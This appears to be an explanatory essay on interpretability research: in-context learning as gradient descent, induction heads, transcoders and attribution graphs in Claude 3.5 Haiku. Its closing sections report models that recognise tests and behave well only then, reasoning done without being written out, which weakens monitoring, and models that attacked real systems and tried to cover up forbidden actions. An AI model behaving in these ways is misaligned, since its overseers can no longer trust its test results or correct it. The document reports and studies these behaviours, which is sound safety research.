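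A researcher can show that a system uses some information by removing it and seeing what changes, but this doesn't reveal what the affected part does. Silencing a song area in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, yet the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden silencing seems to disturb other areas that depend on the song area. In language models, later parts sometimes compensate similarly for an attention component that a researcher has removed. To identify a part's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly what it is supposed to do and designing an intervention for which rival accounts predict different results. Checking whether errors depend on the difference between a and b can distinguish the clock and pizza algorithms, while removing a frequency can't, because it would harm both.

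The roles then have to fit together. In mice preparing to lick, for example, both halves of the brain contain activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each half can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which recordings of either half alone could not have shown.

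Hu and colleagues also advise researchers to check which features of an explanation stay the same across networks or conditions, and to reconsider the level of description if the details keep changing. McCracken and colleagues did this when they looked for a common strategy behind the clock and pizza algorithms.

Each of these steps depends on how the researcher measures the system. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Earlier analyses of multiplication had found a jumble of frequencies, which suggested a less intelligible method than the one for addition. The jumble came from using waves suited to addition. With waves suited to multiplication, a few clear frequencies appeared, showing that the network converts multiplication into addition by using a kind of logarithm. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which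 is 5.

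## Small transformers as models of how language models learn from examples in a prompt

Most researchers who study trained AI systems want to explain large language models, but these are much harder to analyse than networks that do clock-face addition. Many researchers therefore train a small network on a simplified version of something a language model does, and study that instead. The small network is a *stand-in model*, a simpler model studied in place of the target system. (Researchers also train stand-ins to imitate one particular network.) The small network is related to the language model as an image classifier is to the visual cortex, so it raises the same question of whether the two systems work by the same mechanism.

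The best-known case concerns *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", a model will usually continue with "Rome". Its weights do not change, so whatever it learned from the examples exists only in its activity while it processes the prompt. Researchers first noticed this ability in GPT-3 in 2020. It was surprising because GPT-3 had been trained to predict text, not to practise tasks from examples.

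### A layer that takes a step of gradient descent

Theorists often study in-context learning with linear regression. Each prompt gives input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, then a new input, and the network has to predict the output. The rule changes with every prompt, so memorising rules doesn't help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the best answers are known in advance and that the task deliberately leaves out the meanings of words. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), small transformers trained on such prompts did almost as well as least squares, the standard method of choosing the rule with the smallest total squared error on the examples.

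von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a mechanism. Gradient descent is the usual way of adjusting a network's weights in training. They suggested that a transformer does this to a second, much smaller model that exists only in its activity, while its own weights stay fixed.

Suppose that a prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and that the smaller model predicts y as w·x. Its error on the examples is

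L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one step of gradient descent changes w by

Δw = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The expression in brackets is the error on one example, so examples that the model predicts badly change w more. If w starts at 0, that error is simply yᵢ, and after one step the prediction for a new input x is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input 3 and η = 0.4, the step gives w = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so the prediction is 6, which is right if the rule is y = 2x. One step rarely gives exactly the right answer. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, the same η gives w = 4 and a prediction of 12 instead of 6. The learning rate found in training therefore has to suit the typical prompt.

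An attention layer can do the same calculation. It computes a *key* and a *value* for each example and a *query* for the new input, multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, and adds up the results. If the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ and the query is x, this gives Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), and a fixed multiplier supplies η/N. In the first example, the layer computes 2×3 + 4×6 = 30 and multiplies it by 0.2 to get 6. Ordinary attention first puts the matches through a softmax, so the result would be a weighted average of 2 and 4, which can't reach 6 unless a later step rescales it. Von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax in their main experiments and call the result linear attention.

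They trained a single layer of this kind on problems with ten inputs and ten examples. After they corrected for a difference in scale, the trained weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. The layer and the gradient step made almost identical predictions, which got worse in the same way on numbers larger than those in training. This is much better evidence than matching outputs alone, because each term in the equation corresponds to something in the network, as Kaplan and Craver's condition requires. But a single linear layer can't do much else. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one gradient step is the best such a layer can do, so successful training had to find it.

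Von Oswald and colleagues found that transformers with several layers did better than the same number of steps of ordinary gradient descent. A modified version of gradient descent, which also transforms the inputs at every step, matched the transformers almost perfectly. The researchers had been able to line up the trained weights of a one-layer network with their construction, but they could not do this for a five-layer network, so the evidence for that match comes mostly from the network's behaviour.

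Other researchers have reached different conclusions about small transformers trained on the same kind of task. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they behave more like a faster family of methods that also use the curvature of the error. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small transformer that computes the least-squares answer from a formula instead of step by step. The paper calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear".

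Some transformers may not have learned a general method. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) tested a 12-layer transformer on regression targets outside its training range. Making the targets ten times larger multiplied the mean squared error by 100 million. In gradient descent from zero, the predictions would also grow tenfold, so the squared error would grow only a hundredfold. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), researchers altered prompts to make a transformer give a chosen wrong answer, and least squares responded quite differently to the same prompts. Linear regression, like modular addition, seems easy enough to have several solutions.

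### Whether a pretrained language model does the same

von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings "to only explain a limited part of a complex process", but they also hypothesised that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms. Some later work has dropped the caution. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026), for example, cites the finding that transformers learn in context by implicit gradient descent and builds on it as though it held for language models generally.

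Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that this confuses two claims: that some set of weights can make a transformer carry out gradient descent on a given task, and that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The regression experiments support only the first claim, because the networks were trained only on regression problems in a fixed format.

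Shen and colleagues tested the second claim on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it up to eight examples of a task in its prompt. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples by gradient descent and tested it with no examples in the prompt. The two methods gave clearly different results. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model classified news stories with 42% accuracy. Fine-tuning needed 512 examples to reach 69%, which was comparable to in-context learning with a few.

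They also compared the ten next words to which each version gave the highest probability. These overlapped less between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. This evidence seems weaker than it looks, because fine-tuned versions with different learning rates or amounts of training also mostly had little overlap with one another.

The order of the examples provides a neater test, because gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples regardless of order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA the same eight examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning. Common variants of gradient descent, including some that depend on order, were also less sensitive to it than the model. The result rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent but not a rough version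 of it, since a language model processes the early examples before it reaches the later ones.

Shen and colleagues' argument from the weights is less convincing. In von Oswald's construction, more than 99.99% of the weights that compute keys and queries would be zero in a model of LLaMA's size, and LLaMA has far fewer zeros. But von Oswald and colleagues note that their construction isn't unique, and a network could do the same calculation in different coordinates with hardly any zeros.

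A more serious limitation is that fine-tuning changes LLaMA's own weights, whereas the hypothesis concerns a smaller model inside it. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by fine-tuning only the weights that compute values in one layer, but the result still didn't match in-context learning. They couldn't search every part of the network, and conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

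### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Other researchers began with the parts of language models. Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which work in parallel, each with its own keys, queries and values. An *induction head* attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. If a text has mentioned "Anna Petrov" and "Anna" appears again, the head makes "Petrov" a more likely prediction for the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued, largely from experiments with small attention-only transformers, that such heads are the main source of in-context learning.

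In 2023, two groups found evidence for a different mechanism. Some heads carry a summary of the task, which researchers can extract as a list of numbers called a *function vector*. Adding it to a model's activity makes the model do the task without any examples, as with the list that turned "good" into "bad". To find these *function-vector heads*, researchers record each head's average output on prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is, and give one head its average output back. The head's score is

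p(correct answer, with the head's output restored) − p(correct answer, without it)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, especially in the larger models. Heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated, so they also disabled induction heads while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads alone. In models with more than a billion weights, this did about as little harm as disabling heads at random.

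The earlier work had instead mostly measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token (roughly, word) of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads did matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Studying small models also misled people. In the model with 70 million weights, disabling either kind of head had similar effects on learning from examples, so someone who studied only that model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about a larger one.

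A small transformer can also develop differently from the language model it represents. In seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. A small network trained briefly might therefore develop induction heads but not function-vector heads.

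In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests on three language models based on a design with 3 billion weights. One had 36 ordinary layers. The second started with four layers, and the researchers repeatedly duplicated some of them during training until it also had 36. The third used a block of eight layers twice. The researchers trained all three on the same text in the same order. They and their co-author Johannes von Oswald describe the earlier gradient-descent result as applying to "restricted regression settings".

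Disabling function-vector heads harmed learning from examples more than disabling induction heads did in every model, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But the models with duplicated or reused layers depended more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. Ten of the 12 strongest induction heads in the model that grew were descended from two heads in its original four layers. How much a model relies on each mechanism therefore depends partly on how its developers built it, so it is risky to generalise even from one language model to another.

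The effect of disabling induction heads also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that were predicting artificial sequences. Disabling the induction heads reduced the performance of the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads detect repeated patterns, which these sequences contain, so this doesn't contradict the results on tasks such as naming opposites.

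None of these experiments directly refutes the gradient-descent account. They show which heads a model needs, but not how it calculates a function vector from the examples, and that calculation could involve something like a gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be a special case of gradient descent. However, the experiments on heads intervene on the language models themselves, whereas most of the evidence for gradient descent comes from networks that were never trained on text.

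### The search for gradient descent in large models

In 2025 and 2026, several papers connected context with learning in larger models, though not always in a way that supports the original account. One result can sound like a confirmation. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is equivalent to a change in the block's weights, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves an exact version for the design of Google's Gemma models. The basic algebra is short. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input z by a table of weights W, and that the prompt changes the input to z + d. Then

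W(z + d) = (W + ΔW)z, where ΔW = (Wd)zᵀ/‖z‖²

With single numbers, if W is 2 and the prompt changes the input from 3 to 4, the output is 8. A weight of 8/3 would give the same output from the original input. This works for any d, even if the prompt teaches the model nothing, so it doesn't show that the change in weights reduces any error. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more realistic blocks but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

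*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three language models, including GPT-4o-mini, with two simple classifiers that received the same examples. The classifiers were logistic regression, chosen to represent gradient descent, and nearest neighbours, which gives a text the most common label among similar examples. The language models agreed slightly more often with nearest neighbours. This is evidence against the idea that language models fit a classifier thoroughly, but hardly at all against the idea that they take a single gradient step, because the formula for a single step, (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), is also a vote in which more similar examples count for more.

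The same study found that the language models did much better than both classifiers when the examples weren't closely relevant. Given 20 examples, they classified 92–93% of film reviews correctly, compared with 73% for the classifiers. The language models had probably already learned to recognise a favourable review and needed the examples mainly to identify the task. A transformer trained only on regression has no such prior learning, so it can't show how a model combines the examples with what it has already learned.

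The best evidence for something like gradient descent comes from how language models respond to surprising examples. In the formula for Δw, the size of the update depends on the error, so a model that learns this way should change its later behaviour more after a surprising example. People show this pattern when they reuse sentence structures they have just encountered, such as "gave a book to her" instead of "gave her a book". They are more likely to reuse a structure if the verb they encountered it with usually takes the other one, and an earlier study had found the same in language models.

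In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the cause in three Llama models. They extracted function vectors from prompts containing one of the two structures and found that the vectors contained information about how unexpected the structure was. Editing this information changed the models' later choices in the way a gradient update would. But the unedited vectors did not produce a stronger effect after more surprising sentences, so the models don't seem to use the information there. The error-driven part of the learning may happen outside these vectors, or the models may produce the pattern in another way.

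Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested 24 models with up to 70 billion weights on sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted, then have to revise this at "ran". In most models, a more surprising revision led the model to give the mistaken structure a lower probability in a later sentence, as error-driven learning predicts. But the abandoned interpretation also made the models more likely to write sentences with that structure, the opposite of what error-driven learning predicts. This effect was about three-quarters as strong as if the deer really had been the object of "hunted". In the two models with 32 and 70 billion weights, it almost disappeared when Ding replaced the internal activity at "the deer", which the models had computed before reaching "ran".

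These results suggest that some, but not all, in-context learning in large models is sensitive to errors. This sensitivity isn't specific to gradient descent either, since updating beliefs by the rules of probability also produces larger changes after a surprise. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) proposes a related account for prompts that include a score for each example. It reports that several language models paid more attention to examples with higher scores, but its proof that in-context learning is equivalent to policy gradient holds exactly only under simplifying conditions. Von Oswald and colleagues found gradient descent in a single layer by matching the steps of the calculation to the network's weights, but nobody seems to have done this for a large language model.

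### What small models can contribute

A defender of small models can reasonably reply that they were never meant to establish how large language models learn from a prompt. Before the regression experiments, it wasn't obvious that a network with fixed weights could run a learning algorithm on its input. The construction shows that one attention layer can run a simple learning algorithm, and this remains true whatever researchers later find about LLaMA. It also gave researchers specific things to look for in large models, such as outputs that don't depend on the order of the examples and larger changes after larger errors.

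The history of induction heads supports this defence. Researchers first worked out how these heads operate in very small transformers, then found them in models thousands of times larger. Results from the small models correctly predicted that the larger models would have induction heads and what the heads would do, but not how much the larger models would depend on them to learn from examples. A mechanism found in a stand-in is therefore worth looking for in the system being studied, but researchers have to measure its importance again there.

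The gradient-descent explanation has not yet passed even the first of these steps in language models. Shen and colleagues accept that simpler settings are a natural place to start, but want them to resemble real ones more closely. A small transformer trained on ordinary text, for example, might be a more informative stand-in because, like a large language model, it would have to develop in-context learning without being rewarded for it directly. If researchers found a gradient step in it, they would have a better reason to expect one in a large model and a better idea of which layers to search.

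## Explaining a language model with a simpler model trained to imitate it

A small transformer may learn a task differently from the large language model it represents. To imitate the large model more closely, researchers can replace some of its parts with new ones that are easier to interpret. They train each new part on the large model's own activity to produce the same output as the part it replaces. This is similar to fitting a network to recordings from a mouse's brain, except that the recordings of the language model have no gaps or noise.

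A transformer's attention layers alternate with MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which are blocks of hidden units that process the information at each word. MLPs are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the usual explanation, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit to help represent many concepts. Researchers call this *superposition*.

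### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to reproduce a layer's activity after passing it through a very large set of units called *features*. A penalty during training keeps most features at zero for any given word, which pushes each one to specialise. Many features respond to things people can recognise, such as references to Texas. But the same activity can be divided up in other ways. Hu and colleagues note that separately trained autoencoders may find different individual features, though the features together tend to cover the same patterns of activity.

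A *transcoder* is similar in design to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders. Transcoders also make calculations easier to trace, because each feature's effect on later features is a simple multiplication.

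Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, admits to having underappreciated the change from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activity contains, and if it reproduces that activity accurately, it is at worst an awkward description. A transcoder describes a calculation, and it can get the right results by calculating them differently from the original model.

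### Anthropic's replacement models

Ameisen and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features' activities and the predicted MLP output are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

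ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_kℓ · a_k, summed over layers k up to ℓ

E and D are tables of trained weights, and JumpReLU turns any number below a threshold into zero and leaves the rest alone. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the difference between the predicted outputs and the MLPs' real ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is based on a sum over every feature i. Here a_i is the feature's activity, ‖d_i‖ is the size of its output weights, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. If c·‖d_i‖ is 1, one feature with an activity of 3 contributes 0.995 to the sum, while three features with an activity of 1 together contribute 2.28. Training therefore favours one strong feature over several weaker ones.

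The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model had an error of 11.5%, with 88 features active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion weights would take about 3,800 hours on a high-end AI chip.

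A *replacement model* keeps the original attention layers but uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, a mismatch on half the test prompts is a large gap for a model meant to explain the original.

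To close the gap between the replacement model's outputs and the original's, researchers build a separate *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error on that prompt at every layer and fix the attention patterns to those of the original model. This correction guarantees that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

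The researchers use the local model to draw an *attribution graph* of the steps that led to one output. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. The strength of each link is the activity of the first node multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second. A full graph can have millions of links, so a program removes the less influential ones. Cutting the number of nodes tenfold typically loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

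### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. A parallel path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths produce 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

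The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for having this extra step. Before the threshold, a unit's total is one quantity that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Call the total f(a, b). Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

To detect a sum of 5, a unit would need a positive total for both pairs on the left. But then at least one total on the right would also be positive, and the unit would respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well. A single layer therefore can't go directly from the two numbers to their sum. The same restriction applies to the original model's units, which makes it less likely that the table is an artifact of the transcoder.

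Ameisen and colleagues checked the paths by intervening on the original model. When they reversed the sign of the features for a first number ending in 6, the last-digit path collapsed, the size estimate mostly survived, and the model answered 98. Adding 9 to 9 would give that final 8, but reversing the features for 9 gave 91, while adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2. The experiment supports the separation between the two paths better than it supports any particular account of how the wrong digit arises.

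The same "6 + 9" feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so the answer is 1995. Replacing the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature changed the prediction to 1998. The change had the predicted effect in a setting the researchers had not used to identify the feature, so it is stronger evidence for the feature's role than the original sum.

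Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method children learn at school. The graph for that conversation showed the same parallel paths as before, so asking a model how it works is not a reliable substitute for examining its computation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition through a separate process that did not have to match them.

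Addition is also unusually easy to check. The researchers could plot each feature's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, which exposed mistakes in labels based on ordinary examples of text. For instance, they had mislabelled a "6 + 9" feature as representing any answer that ends in 5. A feature that seems to concern harmful requests can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every case.

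Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes. Many failures involve attention, because the method takes the attention pattern as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it doesn't show the induction head that found the name. Other graphs fail because the transcoder fails. When a request for malicious software had scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were corrections, which nobody can interpret. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a model may invent an answer because something has switched off its features for declining to answer.

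### Matching the outputs by another route

These failures at least tend to be visible in the graph. A transcoder that imitates an MLP accurately by a different mechanism is harder to notice, and Olah built a very simple example of one. The target layer receives a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

y_i = |x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly these two features for each number. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed an additional feature,

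p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

which responds to p and outputs p. The ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to that list. The transcoder had memorised an example that means nothing special to the target layer.

The sparsity penalty encourages a transcoder to memorise repeated data, because one active feature is penalised less than three. Olah found that memorising features appeared only when the data contained repetition and training rewarded sparsity, and that the product of the two determined the strength of the effect. Language models also memorise repeated passages, and in those cases a memorising feature would be correct. Someone who finds such a feature can't tell from the transcoder alone whether the language model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

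A small change to the input reveals the difference. Let λ be 1 and b be 2. Given p, the feature has an activity of 1 and the transcoder correctly returns (1, 1, 1) as the first three outputs. If the first input falls to 0.9, the target returns (0.9, 1, 1). But the feature's activity falls to 0.9, so the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) as long as the ordinary features stay inactive.

Olah points out that a transcoder can depart only so far from the model's own computation, since it replaces one step at a time. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory must match after every step probably use the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders lose some of this protection because an early feature can write directly to a much later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the resulting error in a small network of logical operations whose true circuit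 is known. The transcoder represented a calculation with several successive steps as a sum of single steps, a form that the usual sparsity penalties favoured. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues had seen a mild version of this. For a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. The researchers mostly regard this as helpful because the shorter graph is easier to read. However, the ordinary transcoders also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other, and the cross-layer version did not show this.

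The transcoder's tendency to remove intermediate steps affects some conclusions more than others. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. The direct path could be an artefact of this bias, but the Texas step is unlikely to be. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the Texas step by replacing its features with those for California, after which the model answered "Sacramento".

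### Attempts to make the replacement faithful

Interventions on the original model, like the one with California, are the main safeguard. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the graphs predict the effects of such interventions by switching off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The predicted effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real ones. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, and compared the responses. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The discrepancy grew over later layers, and errors in the size of the response grew much faster than errors in its direction. Larger transcoders matched the original's outputs better but did slightly worse on this test, much as the networks that best fit undisturbed mouse cortex were worse at predicting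 the effects of light.

Some of the successful interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. With the attention fixed, arithmetic nearly guarantees that a feature will affect the next one as the graph predicts, so the real test is the effects further along. The researchers also usually pushed features to negative values instead of switching them off, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's final output, which are simpler to interpret than changes in other features. But the output changes also depend on how hard the researchers push a feature and in which layers.

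An experiment on poetry shows what a good intervention looks like. The model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". It might have written the second line word by word and found a rhyme at the end, or chosen the rhyme in advance. The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at the line break, the last word changed. The same intervention at any other word had no effect, which is hard to explain if the model finds its rhymes at the last moment. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan its rhymes.

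Olah's remedy is to train the transcoder to respond to small changes as the target does. The *Jacobian* of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute-value example, the target's Jacobian at p has entries only on the diagonal, because each output depends on one input. The memorising feature links all three. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two tables,

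‖J_target − J_transcoder‖²

which a program can estimate cheaply by trying random small changes. The memorising feature disappeared, although some of the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents this as a preliminary result in a toy problem. A transcoder could cheat by using features with large weights that are barely active, which would change the Jacobian at little cost in sparsity. In a real model, superposition also blurs the Jacobian, so a perfect match might not even be desirable.

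Both remedies try to make the imitation work the way the original model does. Other researchers avoid imitation by breaking up the model's own weights. They write a table of weights W as a sum of simpler tables, W = W₁ + W₂ + …, and look for a division in which the model needs only a few of them to process each input. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, which leaves less room for a mechanism the model doesn't use. In early 2025 Ameisen and colleagues wrote that such methods had shown initial success in small-scale settings.

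Reading weights is also difficult, because millions of features share the same residual stream. In the 18-layer model, even some of the largest weights between features connected pairs that were never active together in a large sample of text. A diagram that included them would be full of connections that do nothing. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied this problem in a single-layer transformer, scoring each weight by how much it affects the output and whether the effect helps. They chose such a small model because nobody had yet identified specific useless weights in a trained transformer, which suggests that researchers are far from reading a large model this way.

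A more radical solution is to train a model that is easy to interpret from the start. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, then pruned them to find small circuits that performed particular tasks. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the main results but found evidence that the circuits did not reflect what the whole model was computing. This is less surprising given that the tiny exclusive-or network had 85 working circuits. Even a faithful circuit would explain only the sparse model, not the ordinary models that people already use.

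### What tests of behaviour leave open

Developers decide whether a model is safe to release partly by testing how it behaves. Suppose two models behave well in all of 1,000 tests. One would behave well anywhere, but the other behaves well only when its internal activity indicates that it is being tested. Another thousand tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, just as repeating the four ordinary inputs wouldn't distinguish exclusive-or networks A and B.

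Several system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, already describe models that recognise tests. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, discusses the earlier case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in Anthropic's tests for misalignment but sometimes remarked that it was probably in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some settings.

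Such an experiment provides information that no number of ordinary tests could. It doesn't settle the cause, though, because suppressing the activity might also damage something else that supports good behaviour. Suppressing unrelated features by the same amount and comparing the results would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Bad behaviour can have more than one cause too. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got them all right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. If the model had been choosing wrong answers on purpose, accuracy should have fallen well below the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers traced much of the effect to attention. Features for harm and refusal combined to stop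 certain attention heads from attending to the correct answer, and suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Someone who saw only the answers might have blamed deliberate deception or ignorance, which would require different responses.

Developers can also read the reasoning that models write out before answering, but this may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 was harmless, but a developer who relies on written reasoning to catch dangerous plans needs it to reflect what the model is doing.

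### Whether full mechanism is necessary

In an update published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models by decomposing them into parts. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. The team also wants to detect such behaviour from the models' internal activity as it happens.

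Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommend working directly on important safety problems and measuring progress on tasks with testable results. On this view, a method that reliably predicts or changes a model's behaviour is useful even if nobody can describe the whole mechanism. Nanda argues in his talk that simple ways of steering a model can work better than complicated ones. The podcaster Robert Wiblin introduces an interview with Nanda by saying that the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead", because the technical and practical barriers are too great.

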